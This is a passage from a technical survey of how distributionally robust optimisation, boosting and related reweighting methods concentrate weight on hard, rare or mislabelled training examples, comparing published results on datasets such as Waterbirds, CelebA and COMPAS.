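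| Dataset | Random selection | Highest loss | Largest gradient | Gradient-based, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 61% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 85% | 28% | 23% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 42% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 50% | 4% | 4% | 48% |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 36% | 50% | 82% |
| CINIC-10, 10% label noise | 78% | 16% | 16% | 79% |

High-loss selection was slightly better than random selection on the original CIFAR-10 but far worse once some labels were wrong. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset of small photographs, it performed badly even without added noise, so wrong labels cannot be the only problem.

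The method in the last column serves as a control. It picks images with large gradients more often but reduces their weight to compensate, so every image counts equally on average. It did about as well as random selection, even with wrong labels, so the damage seems to come from the changed weights rather than from seeing hard images more often.

*Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported that on three datasets with 10% label noise, most of the examples selected for high loss were mislabelled. To address this, Mindermann and colleagues subtract a reference model's loss, an idea also used in language-model training.

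They also criticise high-loss selection for favouring rare classes, which matter little for average accuracy. But favouring them is the intended effect when the goal is worst-group accuracy. High-loss selection picks out both rare classes and mislabelled examples, and for this goal the rare classes need more weight and the mislabelled examples less.

Evidence for the second half of the cycle is less direct. When Liu and colleagues tracked CVaR on Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected images kept fluctuating, so the weight did move. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues found that the average test accuracy of a CVaR model had a standard deviation of 11.5 points across epochs, compared with 0.7 for average-loss training. Neither experiment followed individual examples, so neither shows that weight leaves an example because the network has memorised it.

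### Temporary and lasting concentration

Whether uneven weights even out again depends on how the weighting rule behaves as the losses shrink. Most of what follows is reasoning from the formulas, because few published studies measure the weights over a long training run.

The weights in CVaR, chi-square DRO and focal loss can stay uneven however small the losses become. Weights proportional to $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is an example's current loss, become equal again as the losses shrink, because the differences between the losses vanish.

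For two groups $j$ and $k$ that start with equal weight, the accumulated weights in Group DRO satisfy

$$\ln\frac{g_j^{(T)}}{g_k^{(T)}}=\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(L_j^{(t)}-L_k^{(t)}\right).$$

The ratio between the weights stays bounded if this sum does. Suppose the difference in loss starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 1% at each step, so that the differences add up to 50. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the weight ratio ends at $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, and stays there after both losses have vanished. With a step size of 0.01, it ends at 1.6 to 1. If the difference never shrinks, the ratio grows without limit for any step size.

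The group weights did settle in the six-image test by Zhai and colleagues, but that is a single measurement on a linear model.

Uneven weights may do no harm if all the losses still go to zero, as in the two-input example where each step put all the weight on one example. Lasting harm is more likely when some losses cannot reach zero. The remedies for the two failures therefore conflict. Strong L2 regularisation and early stopping keep the weights relevant by preventing the model from fitting every example, but they also keep the losses high on wrong labels that the model could otherwise have memorised, so a loss-based rule continues to give those examples more weight.

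A similar problem can arise in small models. In *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, Holland and Hamada (2024) studied SharpDRO, which combines updates like those of Group DRO with training for low loss at nearby parameter values. Its groups are levels of image corruption. Previous tests had used only networks that could classify every training image correctly, which nearly eliminates the gap in difficulty between easy and hard images. With a much smaller network, accuracy averaged equally over the corruption levels fell sharply. Holland and Hamada attribute the drop to the wider gap, which fits the argument here, but the drop alone does not show that the weights had concentrated.

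### Removing the hardest examples

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested whether the hardest examples cause DRO's poor results. They trained a two-layer network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending, and measured accuracy on four overlapping groups: white people, people of other races, men and women. Both CVaR and chi-square DRO had lower average and worst-group test accuracy than average-loss training, and their accuracy jumped up and down between epochs.

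Zhai and colleagues then trained a model on the average loss and removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss. They did this five times, with a new model each time, removing 1,000 examples in total. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became stable and performed well. When Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, average-loss training changed only slightly, but both DRO methods performed worse and became unstable again.

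The results with flipped labels are good evidence that DRO is sensitive to label noise. The first part of the experiment, which removed a fifth of the training data, is harder to interpret. Average-loss training gets about 31% of test cases wrong on COMPAS, so many of the removed examples probably represented people whose behaviour was unusual given the recorded features, and their labels may have been correct. Removing these examples makes reoffending look much more predictable than it is.

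Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), ignores a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples before it applies DRO. In each batch of $n$ examples, it drops the $\lfloor\varepsilon n\rfloor$ highest losses and takes a training step on the CVaR or chi-square loss of the rest. With the losses 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 1.00 and 3.00, setting $\varepsilon=0.2$ drops the last one. CVaR with $\alpha=0.5$ then gives the losses of 0.20 and 1.00 half the weight each. DORO makes a new selection in every batch, so it never removes an example for good.

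The table gives worst-group accuracy for the best settings. The CelebA and CivilComments results cover 16 groups each.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

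DORO improved on the matching DRO method in all six comparisons, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of them (chi-square on CelebA and both methods on CivilComments). DORO also made training steadier. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs on CelebA fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square DRO.

These results depend on choosing the model by worst-group validation accuracy. When Zhai and colleagues chose the model without group labels on CelebA, CVaR with DORO reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.8% to 45.4%, depending on the selection criterion, while average-loss training reached about 45%.

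### The objection that DORO drops the minority

The examples with the highest loss may belong to the group the method is meant to help. On CelebA the batches had 400 images, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ drops the four with the highest loss from each batch. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training data, or 3.4 images per batch on average. If the model misclassifies most of them, the four dropped images could easily include nearly all the blond men in a batch.

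Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and fell when $\varepsilon$ was larger. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. Accuracy would also fall if larger values of $\varepsilon$ removed more of the minority group. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the dropped images were mislabelled or were correctly labelled images of blond men.

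Zhai and colleagues prove that losses alone cannot, in general, distinguish genuine hard examples from noise. Suppose model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the training data and zero on the rest, and model B has a loss of 0.5 everywhere. With $\alpha=0.1$, if the difficult 1% is genuine, A has a CVaR of 1.0, so B is better by 0.5. If the difficult 1% is noise, A has a CVaR of zero on the clean data and is better by 0.5. The training data are the same in both cases, so any method that chooses between A and B will pick the model with the higher CVaR, by 0.5, in one of them.

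DORO does come with a guarantee for the worst group, but it is weak when that group is small. If $\sigma$ limits the root-mean-square loss on clean data, the worst group's loss is at most the larger of three times the CVaR-DORO loss and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

provided $\varepsilon$ is at least the true noise level. With the smallest group's share of CelebA as $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, this second limit is about $25\sigma$.

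On the same figures, mislabelled examples may explain why small values of $\alpha$ work badly. If 0.5% of examples are mislabelled and all of them have high loss, they can take up to 5% of the weight at $\alpha=0.1$ and up to 59% at $\alpha=0.0085$, the true size of the smallest group. The best values of $\alpha$ for CVaR and chi-square DRO on CelebA were between 0.1 and 0.25, far above the group size that theory recommends.

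Methods designed only for wrong labels take the opposite approach to DRO. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) chooses the weights that minimise the weighted loss, from a similar set of allowed weights. With a chi-square radius of 0.25, the hardest of the five examples would get 39% of the weight under DRO and 1% under this rule. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) also favours low-loss examples but gives rarely selected examples another chance, because some high-loss examples have correct labels and help the model generalise.

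In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) base the weights on both the loss and the highest probability that the model gives to any class, which distinguishes an uncertain prediction from a confident disagreement with the label. Three parameters control the weights and are tuned during training on validation data that may itself contain wrong labels. The formula keeps every weight between 1 and 3 before rescaling, so the effective sample size is always at least three quarters of $n$. This prevents collapse but also limits how much the method can help a very small group. Moturu and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy, especially with more label noise.

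DORO's first author has since become more pessimistic about reweighting examples, concluding in *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) that it usually does not work as expected when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

### Boosting with wrong labels

The same problem appeared much earlier in boosting. Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, found that boosting was the most accurate of three methods when there was little or no label noise. With substantial noise, bagging did much better than boosting. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data and does not upweight misclassified examples.

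AdaBoost's weight updates compound from round to round. If the weighted error is 0.3 every time, an example that the models get wrong in five successive rounds has 69 times the weight of one they always get right. After ten rounds the ratio is about 4,800. A wrongly labelled example that contradicts many similar ones can keep gaining weight until a later model fits it, often by misclassifying correctly labelled examples nearby.

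AdaBoost weights each example in proportion to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the ensemble's score and is positive when the vote is correct. An example with $m=-5$ has 148 times the weight of one at the boundary, where $m=0$. LogitBoost replaces AdaBoost's exponential loss with the logistic loss, whose gradient with respect to $m$ is at most twice as large for a badly misclassified example as for one at the boundary. Both losses are convex, so the size of the gradient never falls as $m$ becomes more negative.

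Some later algorithms reduce the weight again. In BrownBoost, the weight is proportional to

$$e^{-(m+s)^2/c},$$

where $c$ is a total training time that the user chooses and $s$ is the time remaining. Early on, $s$ is large and mistakes have most of the weight. By the end, $s$ is zero and the weight is greatest at the boundary. With $c=4$, an example with $m=-5$ then has only 0.2% of the weight of one at the boundary. Choosing $c$ amounts to choosing how many training errors to accept.

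Freund, who introduced BrownBoost, later proposed another such method, RobustBoost, in *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009). According to *Boosting in the presence of label noise* (2013), he was motivated by Long and Servedio's finding that random label noise can defeat any boosting method based on a convex loss of this kind. RobustBoost's success suggests that, once a classifier is roughly right, reducing the weight of all examples far from the boundary can help, whatever their labels.

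*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) compared the four algorithms on artificial and real data with random label errors. BrownBoost and RobustBoost did significantly better than AdaBoost and LogitBoost, with no significant difference within either pair. Limiting the weight of each misclassified example, as LogitBoost does, was therefore not enough to improve significantly on AdaBoost in these tests. But random label errors suit algorithms that reduce the weight of persistently misclassified examples. If those examples are a rare group with correct labels, such an algorithm will neglect that group, as DORO may.

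### When one group takes all the weight

Sharing weight within groups prevents collapse onto single examples, but all the weight can still go to one group. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) showed this in *Focus on the Common Good* with a linear classifier and three groups of artificial data, two with 450 examples and one with 100. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. That group's loss stayed above the others', and Group DRO trained only on that group.

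The weight never moved back because the noisy group still has the highest loss even after the classifier trains on it alone. The classifier's lowest possible loss on that group is about 0.56, which requires it to be less confident than it would be with clean labels. The same classifier has a loss of about 0.36 on clean data, and the difference of 0.20 keeps adding to the noisy group's weight. The clean groups improve only as far as training on the noisy group also helps them.

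Piratla and colleagues tried two other arrangements. In one, they rotated the correct boundary by 30 degrees from each group to the next, and one of the outer groups had two examples. In the other, a shortcut matched the label in a large group, contradicted it in a small one, and was less reliable in the third. The table compares Group DRO with their own method, Common Gradient Descent (CGD). The effective sample sizes assume that Group DRO split the weight equally where it favoured two groups.

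| Setting | Group sizes | Groups with nearly all the weight in Group DRO | Effective sample size | Worst-group test loss, Group DRO | Worst-group test loss, CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 450, 450, 100 | The noisy group of 450 | 450 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Rotated boundary | 499, 499, 2 | One group of 499 and the group of 2 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Shortcut | 490, 490, 20 | One group of 490 and the group of 20 | 77 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

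A low effective sample size makes the problem visible in the second setting, where two examples hold half the weight, but in the first setting the effective sample size is high even though all the weight is on the group with wrong labels.

The loss of 0.35 in the first setting is close to the 0.36 calculated for a classifier with exactly the right boundary. Group DRO may therefore have produced a less confident classifier rather than one that makes many more mistakes. Its learned parameters had about six times the variance of CGD's between runs, so the boundary was probably less reliable too.

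CGD gives more weight to groups whose gradients agree with those of other groups. If $L_k$ is the loss of group $k$ and $\nabla L_k$ its gradient, the update before rescaling is

$$g_k\leftarrow g_k\exp\left(\eta\sum_j\sqrt{L_kL_j}\,\cos(\nabla L_k,\nabla L_j)\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. If every group's gradient were perpendicular to the others, only the term with $j=k$ would remain and the update would match Group DRO's. In the label-noise setting, the clean groups' gradients eventually push the model towards more confident predictions, while the noisy group's gradient pushes it towards less confident ones. The cosines between them become negative, so the noisy group loses weight.

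This protection changes the goal of training. Piratla and colleagues prove that CGD converges to a stationary point of the plain average of the group losses, which does not guarantee a low loss on the worst group. Another option is to penalise uneven group weights. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for a single neuron trained on arbitrarily corrupted labels, with such a penalty as an option.

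The effect was smaller in a deep network. Piratla and colleagues randomised the labels of one large group of handwritten digits and trained a ResNet-18 with strong L2 regularisation to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with Group DRO and 88.8% with CGD. A network trained only on random labels would score about 50%, so Group DRO must have learned from the clean groups at some stage. Piratla and colleagues used clean validation data to choose the training epoch, which could have avoided any damage from later training.

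On the older benchmarks, CGD raised worst-group accuracy over Group DRO by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, with no clear difference on MultiNLI. Group DRO scored below average-loss training on three of four datasets from WILDS, a collection of more realistic tests. Those three involve tumours in tissue images, and land use and wealth in satellite images. On the fourth, CivilComments, Group DRO scored 70.0%, against 56.0% for average-loss training.

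Piratla and colleagues suspect uneven label quality in the two satellite datasets. The people who labelled land use probably knew some regions better than others, and the wealth data come from national surveys of differing quality. This is plausible, but they did not measure label noise in each group. The differences between methods were also small. On land use, for instance, average-loss training reached 32.3% in the worst region and Group DRO 30.8%, with standard deviations of about one point.

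## Entropy penalties, KL penalties and caps on the weights

The usual way to stop weights from collapsing onto a few examples or one group is to make uneven weights costly. Let $p$ be a set of positive reference weights that sum to one, usually equal weights. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the example weights from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

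which is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. KL-penalised DRO subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the weighted loss before it takes the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_q\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right\}.$$

The number $\tau>0$ sets the strength of the penalty and goes by the name of temperature.

### From the penalty to exponential weights

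For a given model the losses are constants, and the worst weights have a closed form. Because the weights must sum to one, at the maximum the derivative with respect to every $q_i$ equals the same constant $\lambda$:

$$\ell_i-\tau\left(\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}+1\right)=\lambda.$$

Solving for $q_i$ gives $p_ie^{\ell_i/\tau}$ times a factor that is the same for every example. Rescaling the weights to sum to one fixes that factor:

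$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\,e^{\ell_j/\tau}.$$

The maximum is unique because the KL divergence is strictly convex in $q$. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) derives these weights for a uniform reference distribution and uses them as sampling probabilities for training examples.

Taking logarithms gives $\ln(q_i/p_i)=\ell_i/\tau-\ln Z$. When this goes back into the penalised objective, as in *Distributionally Robust Segmentation of Abnormal Fetal Brain 3D MRI* (2021), the weighted losses cancel and leave

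$$\tau\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,e^{\ell_i(\theta)/\tau}.$$

Training can minimise this function directly, without a separate step to update the weights. Its gradient is $\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell_i$, where the $q_i$ are the exponential weights above. The objective is close to the average loss at a high temperature and close to the maximum loss at a low one.

With equal reference weights, the KL divergence is $\ln n-H(q)$, where $H(q)=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i$ is the entropy of the weights. Since $\ln n$ is constant, subtracting the KL penalty $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}$ has the same effect on the weights as adding the entropy bonus $\tau H(q)$.

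### How much a penalty spreads the weights

The table applies the formula to the five losses used earlier, with equal reference weights.

| Temperature | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Effective sample size | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.1% | 14.3% | 14.8% | 19.3% | 37.6% | 4.2 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 10.4% | 76.7% | 1.7 | 1.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 99.85% | 1.0 | 2.52 |

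The penalty keeps all the weights positive at every temperature, because an exponential is never zero. But the weights can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that they are spread out. Other kinds of entropy don't remove this problem. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which uses Tsallis entropy, reports a setting in which two of nine groups received more than 94% of the weight.

With cross-entropy, $e^{\ell/\tau} = p^{-1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives an example's recorded label. At a temperature of 1, the example's weight is therefore proportional to $1/p$, which has no upper limit. Suppose a dataset the size of Waterbirds has one mislabelled image with $p = 0.001$, and every other image has a loss of 0.05. The mislabelled image gets a nearly harmless 0.6% of the weight at a temperature of 2, but 17% at 1 and 99.5% at 0.5.

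### A fixed penalty or a fixed limit

DRO can limit the divergence instead of penalising it, by allowing only weights with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\rho$. *RAD-TFM* (2026) points out that, with equal reference weights, this is the same as requiring an entropy of at least $\ln n-\rho$. The exponential of the entropy, which measures the effective number of examples sharing the weight, is then at least $ne^{-\rho}$.

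The worst weights are still exponential, but the temperature now depends on the losses. *RAD-TFM* proves that exactly one temperature gives a divergence of $\rho$, as long as $\rho$ is too small to allow all the weight to move to the highest-loss examples. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the equivalent objective, in which the temperature is one more variable to minimise over:

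$$\min_{\tau>0}\left\{\tau\rho+\tau\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}\right\}.$$

A penalty and a limit can give identical weights for one set of losses but different weights when those losses shrink. At a temperature of 1, the weights on the five losses have a divergence of 0.77, so a limit of $\rho=0.77$ also puts 77% of the weight on the hardest example. If every loss becomes 100 times smaller, the penalty with a temperature of 1 gives weights between 19.8% and 20.4%, while the limit lowers the temperature to 0.01 and keeps 77% on the hardest example.

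Some work treats the two as interchangeable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a temperature to each limit and holds that temperature constant while the model changes, which it describes as an approximation. The approximation is probably accurate only while the losses keep roughly the same scale.

Neither version keeps the weights influential once a model interpolates. If a linear model trained on squared loss fits every example, the span argument gives the same final parameters as average-loss training, whether or not the weights have evened out. With logistic loss and a fixed penalty, the exponential term for an example with score $m$ is

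$$e^{\ell/\tau}=\left(1+e^{-m}\right)^{1/\tau}\approx 1+\frac{e^{-m}}{\tau}$$

when $m$ is large. Putting this into the penalised objective gives approximately the average of $e^{-m}$, which is also what the average logistic loss becomes. The temperature has dropped out.

### Caps on single weights

A KL limit also gives little protection against a single extreme example. Spreading all the weight evenly over a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data requires $\rho$ to be at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$. For the 56 waterbirds on land, that is $\ln(4795/56)\approx4.45$. The same limit allows one image to hold 60% of the weight, with the rest spread evenly over the other 4,794, giving an effective sample size of about 2.7. CVaR with the same $\alpha$ caps every weight at $1/(\alpha n)=1/56$, so its effective sample size can't fall below 56.

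Smooth boosting similarly limits how much weight any example can have. According to *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024), Rocco Servedio formalised the idea in 2003. *Communication Efficient Distributed Agnostic Boosting* (2015) uses a cap of $1/(\varepsilon n)$ for a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$, the same form as CVaR's. After each multiplicative update, the algorithm replaces the weights with the closest weights that satisfy the cap.

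*A Boosting Framework on Grounds of Online Learning* (2014) sets the cap at $k/n$ and guarantees a final classifier with an accuracy of $1-1/k$ on the training data. The guarantee holds because the final classifier has to do better than chance under every allowed weighting. If it got more than $n/k$ examples wrong, spreading all the weight evenly over those mistakes would respect the cap, and the classifier would fail under that weighting. The guarantee doesn't restrict which examples make up the remaining $1/k$, which may be mislabelled examples or an entire small group. Protecting waterbirds on land this way would require a $k$ of at least 86.

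A cap on the weights helps under label noise because, if a fraction $\nu$ of the labels is wrong, the wrongly labelled examples can hold at most $k\nu$ of the weight. *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting* (2020) explains that smoothness keeps this share within what the base learner can tolerate. With 1% wrong labels, the base learner must tolerate up to 10% noise when $k=10$ and up to 86% when $k=86$. A cap loose enough to protect a very small group therefore gives little protection from noise.

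A cap also combines easily with a KL penalty. The best weights are then the exponential ones, with the largest held at the cap and the others scaled up so that the total is one. At a temperature of 0.3 and a cap of one half, the five examples get 1.8%, 2.1%, 3.0%, 43.1% and 50%, and the effective sample size rises from 1.0 to 2.3. If the largest weight were instead clipped to one half and all five then rescaled to sum to one, it would go back up to 99.7%, because the other four are so small.

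Many implementations also cap the weights implicitly. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) describes drawing a batch and computing the exponential weights within it as the straightforward way to train on a large dataset. Each batch then has the same total weight, so an example that appears in one batch per epoch can receive at most a fraction of the epoch's weight equal to the batch size divided by $n$. For Waterbirds and batches of 128, that is 2.7%. If every pair of the five examples forms a batch, the hardest example averages 37% of the weight at a temperature of 1, instead of 77%. The batch size therefore changes the effective penalty, and a temperature tuned at one batch size may not suit another.

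### A generative model as the adversary

Weights that depend only on an example's loss can single out one odd sentence or image. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tried to prevent this by using a language model as the adversary. Their method, Parametric DRO, first trains the language model to assign probabilities to the labelled training sentences. The language model then keeps training alongside the classifier, and each example's weight is proportional to its current probability divided by its probability at the start of this joint training. Similar sentences tend to get similar probabilities, so their weights should rise together.

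Michel and colleagues wanted to keep the adversary within a fixed KL limit, but enforcing one on a language model is impractical, so they used a penalty with a fixed temperature $\tau$. The adversary trains on the ordinary language-modelling loss, with each sentence's loss multiplied by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ and divided by a running average of these factors over recent batches. They also reversed the direction of the KL divergence that the adversary minimises, a change they call a crude approximation.

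A small experiment compared these choices using a linear classifier and two clusters of points, one 50 times as common as the other. Training diverged when the adversary was unrestricted. An approximate KL limit gave a worst-cluster accuracy of 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs. A penalty with a fixed temperature and the divergence reversed gave 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The smaller variation between runs favours penalties over limits, although the experiment also changed the direction of the divergence.

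The main tests used three text datasets. BiasedSST is a set of film reviews with "so," added to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. The classifier had to recognise each review's sentiment. The other two datasets contain about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, labelled for offensive or hateful language, with groups defined by label and dialect. The table shows worst-group accuracy. Only Group DRO had group labels.

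| Method | BiasedSST | Smaller tweet dataset | Larger tweet dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 2.2% | 53.2% | 19.6% |
| KL-limited DRO on single examples | 28.1% | 54.1% | 17.5% |
| Parametric DRO | 35.0% | 69.1% | 30.3% |
| Group DRO | 67.7% | 74.5% | 55.2% |

Parametric DRO's lead over ordinary KL-limited DRO is clear on the smaller tweet dataset, but on the other two datasets its results varied by nine or ten points between runs. When Michel and colleagues used group labels on the validation set to choose the models, the lead on the larger tweet dataset shrank from 13 points to about four. Parametric DRO also lowered average accuracy on BiasedSST from 95.1% to 84.2%.

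The temperature can't explain the gains by itself. Michel and colleagues set it to 0.01, where a loss difference of 0.1 multiplies the weight by about 22,000. If the adversary had followed these weights exactly, it would have concentrated on very few sentences. The language model probably prevented this, because it learned in small steps and could not easily raise the probability of one sentence alone.

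The choice of stopping time also mattered. Michel and colleagues saved the adversary at regular intervals and picked the classifier whose worst loss against all the saved adversaries was lowest. They discarded any adversary with an estimated divergence above $\ln 10$, the value for weights spread evenly over a tenth of the data. On BiasedSST, this method gave a worst-group validation accuracy of 31.3%, compared with 25.2% when they kept every saved adversary and zero when they used average accuracy to choose the stopping point. Using group labels to choose it gave 51.0%.

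### Moving the weights gradually

Group DRO's update already contains a KL penalty of a kind. The new group weights are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_k q_kL_k-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g),$$

where $g$ holds the previous weights. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes such a penalty as implicit in the update. But the reference moves with the weights, so the penalty slows concentration without limiting it.

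Adding a second penalty, $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)$ with equal weights $u$, changes the update to

$$g_k\leftarrow\frac{\left(g_k\,e^{\eta L_k}\right)^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}}{\sum_j\left(g_j\,e^{\eta L_j}\right)^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}}.$$

The exponent is below 1, so each step also pulls the weights back towards equality. With the five losses held constant, $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, the hardest example has 55% of the weight after ten updates and 74% after thirty. Its weight settles at 77%, as the exact formula gives, whereas under plain Group DRO it would keep rising towards 100%. If the losses later fall to zero, the penalised weights become equal again, while Group DRO's stay unequal.

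Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, built this update into an optimiser called ALSO, which updates the model with a version of Adam. To steady the training, it also extrapolates from the last two batches. (The printed pseudocode has the wrong sign on the losses, which would favour easy examples. A simpler algorithm in the same paper has the right one, so this looks like a misprint.)

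They give two reasons for not using the exact weights at each step. Early in training, a high loss may only mean that the model hasn't learned the example yet, and later, exact weights may make the model overfit outliers. Their tests on 14 tabular datasets offer some support. RECOVER, a method that uses the exact exponential weights, had a worse mean score than average-loss training on 12 of the 14, while ALSO had the best mean of all seven methods on 11. But RECOVER also updates the model differently, so the weights may not be the cause of its worse scores. ALSO's gains were mostly small, such as an error of 1.493 against 1.521 on weather forecasts, and the tests measured average performance rather than performance on the worst groups.

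In another test, Feoktistov and colleagues merged the CIFAR-10 classes into two and removed images from one so that the other was up to 50 times as large. ALSO had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and its lead was biggest at ratios of 30 and above. Here its reference weights $p$ gave extra weight to the rare class, and Feoktistov and colleagues say this improved the results significantly. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from this fixed class balancing rather than from the adversary.

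ALSO can weight groups too, but its method is unsuited to small ones. It multiplies each group's weight by a term proportional to the group's total loss, where Group DRO uses the average. This makes equal weights match ordinary training. But it also means that, on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land receive more weight than landbirds on land only if their average loss is more than 62 times as large.

### A KL term that changes nothing

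A KL penalty can affect training only if it is part of the rule that sets the weights. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts the penalty inside the maximisation over group weights, so group $k$'s weight is proportional to $e^{L_k/\lambda}$, where $L_k$ is the group's loss and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, trained small networks on chest scans. One task was to detect COVID-19 in scans from four centres. The other was to distinguish three lung diseases and healthy lungs, with eight groups defined by gender and diagnosis. They update the group weights $w$ with the ordinary Group DRO rule, which contains no KL term, and then update the model to lower

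$$\sum_k w_kL_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,u).$$

The last term depends only on the weights, which are constants during the model's update, so its gradient with respect to the model is zero. As printed, the equations give exactly the same training for every value of $\alpha$. Johnny and colleagues nevertheless credit the penalty with preventing collapse, on the strength of these F1 scores:

| Task | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
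|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 detection | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.726 | 0.835 | – |
| Lung disease | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.787 |

The scores go up and down without a trend, which is consistent with chance variation between runs. On COVID-19 detection, the gain from 0.817 to 0.835 amounts to about seven more correct answers on 308 validation scans. The code may differ from the equations, in which case the penalty could have had some effect.

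Two other details limit what the experiment can show. First, when a group is missing from a batch, the update counts its loss as zero, so its weight falls relative to the others. Only five of the 734 training scans for the lung-disease task are of women with squamous cell carcinoma, and a batch has eight scans, so this group is missing from nearly all batches. With random batches, its loss would have to be about 14 times that of women with adenocarcinoma (125 scans) for its weight to keep up with theirs. Second, Johnny and colleagues attribute the near-zero COVID-19 score at one centre to unusual scans that no reweighting could fix, but their data table lists no COVID-19 cases from that centre in the validation set.

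### Scores that do not depend on the loss

Even a KL penalty in the right place cannot separate minority examples from mislabelled ones, because the weights still depend only on each example's loss and reference weight. Separating them requires other information, which can be built into the reference weights or used in place of the loss.

Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, replaces the loss with a score $f_i$ for each training image. It starts from a validation set with group labels and builds a reference set mainly from the groups that contradict the shortcut. It then uses optimal transport to measure how well each training image matches the reference images with the same label. Optimal transport finds the way to rearrange one set of points into another that minimises the total distance moved, measured here as the squared distance between image features in a pretrained network. The score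 $f_i$ is high if giving image $i$ more weight would increase this total.

The weights minimise $\sum_i q_if_i+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which gives

$$q_i\propto p_i\,e^{-f_i/\tau}.$$

Without the penalty, the image with the lowest score would receive all the weight. The method calculates the weights once and then trains a single model. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 times its value under equal weighting for waterbirds on land, and 6.3 times for landbirds on water. These averages imply that waterbirds on land went from 1.2% to about 12% of the total weight, and that the effective sample size was at most 1,340.

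A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" has a high loss, but it doesn't look like the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. Jo and colleagues tested this by flipping 30% of the training labels at random. The table shows worst-group accuracy. KNN-RAD first corrects labels using similar examples.

| Method | Waterbirds, original labels | Waterbirds, 30% flipped | CelebA, original labels | CelebA, 30% flipped |
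|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 88.3% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
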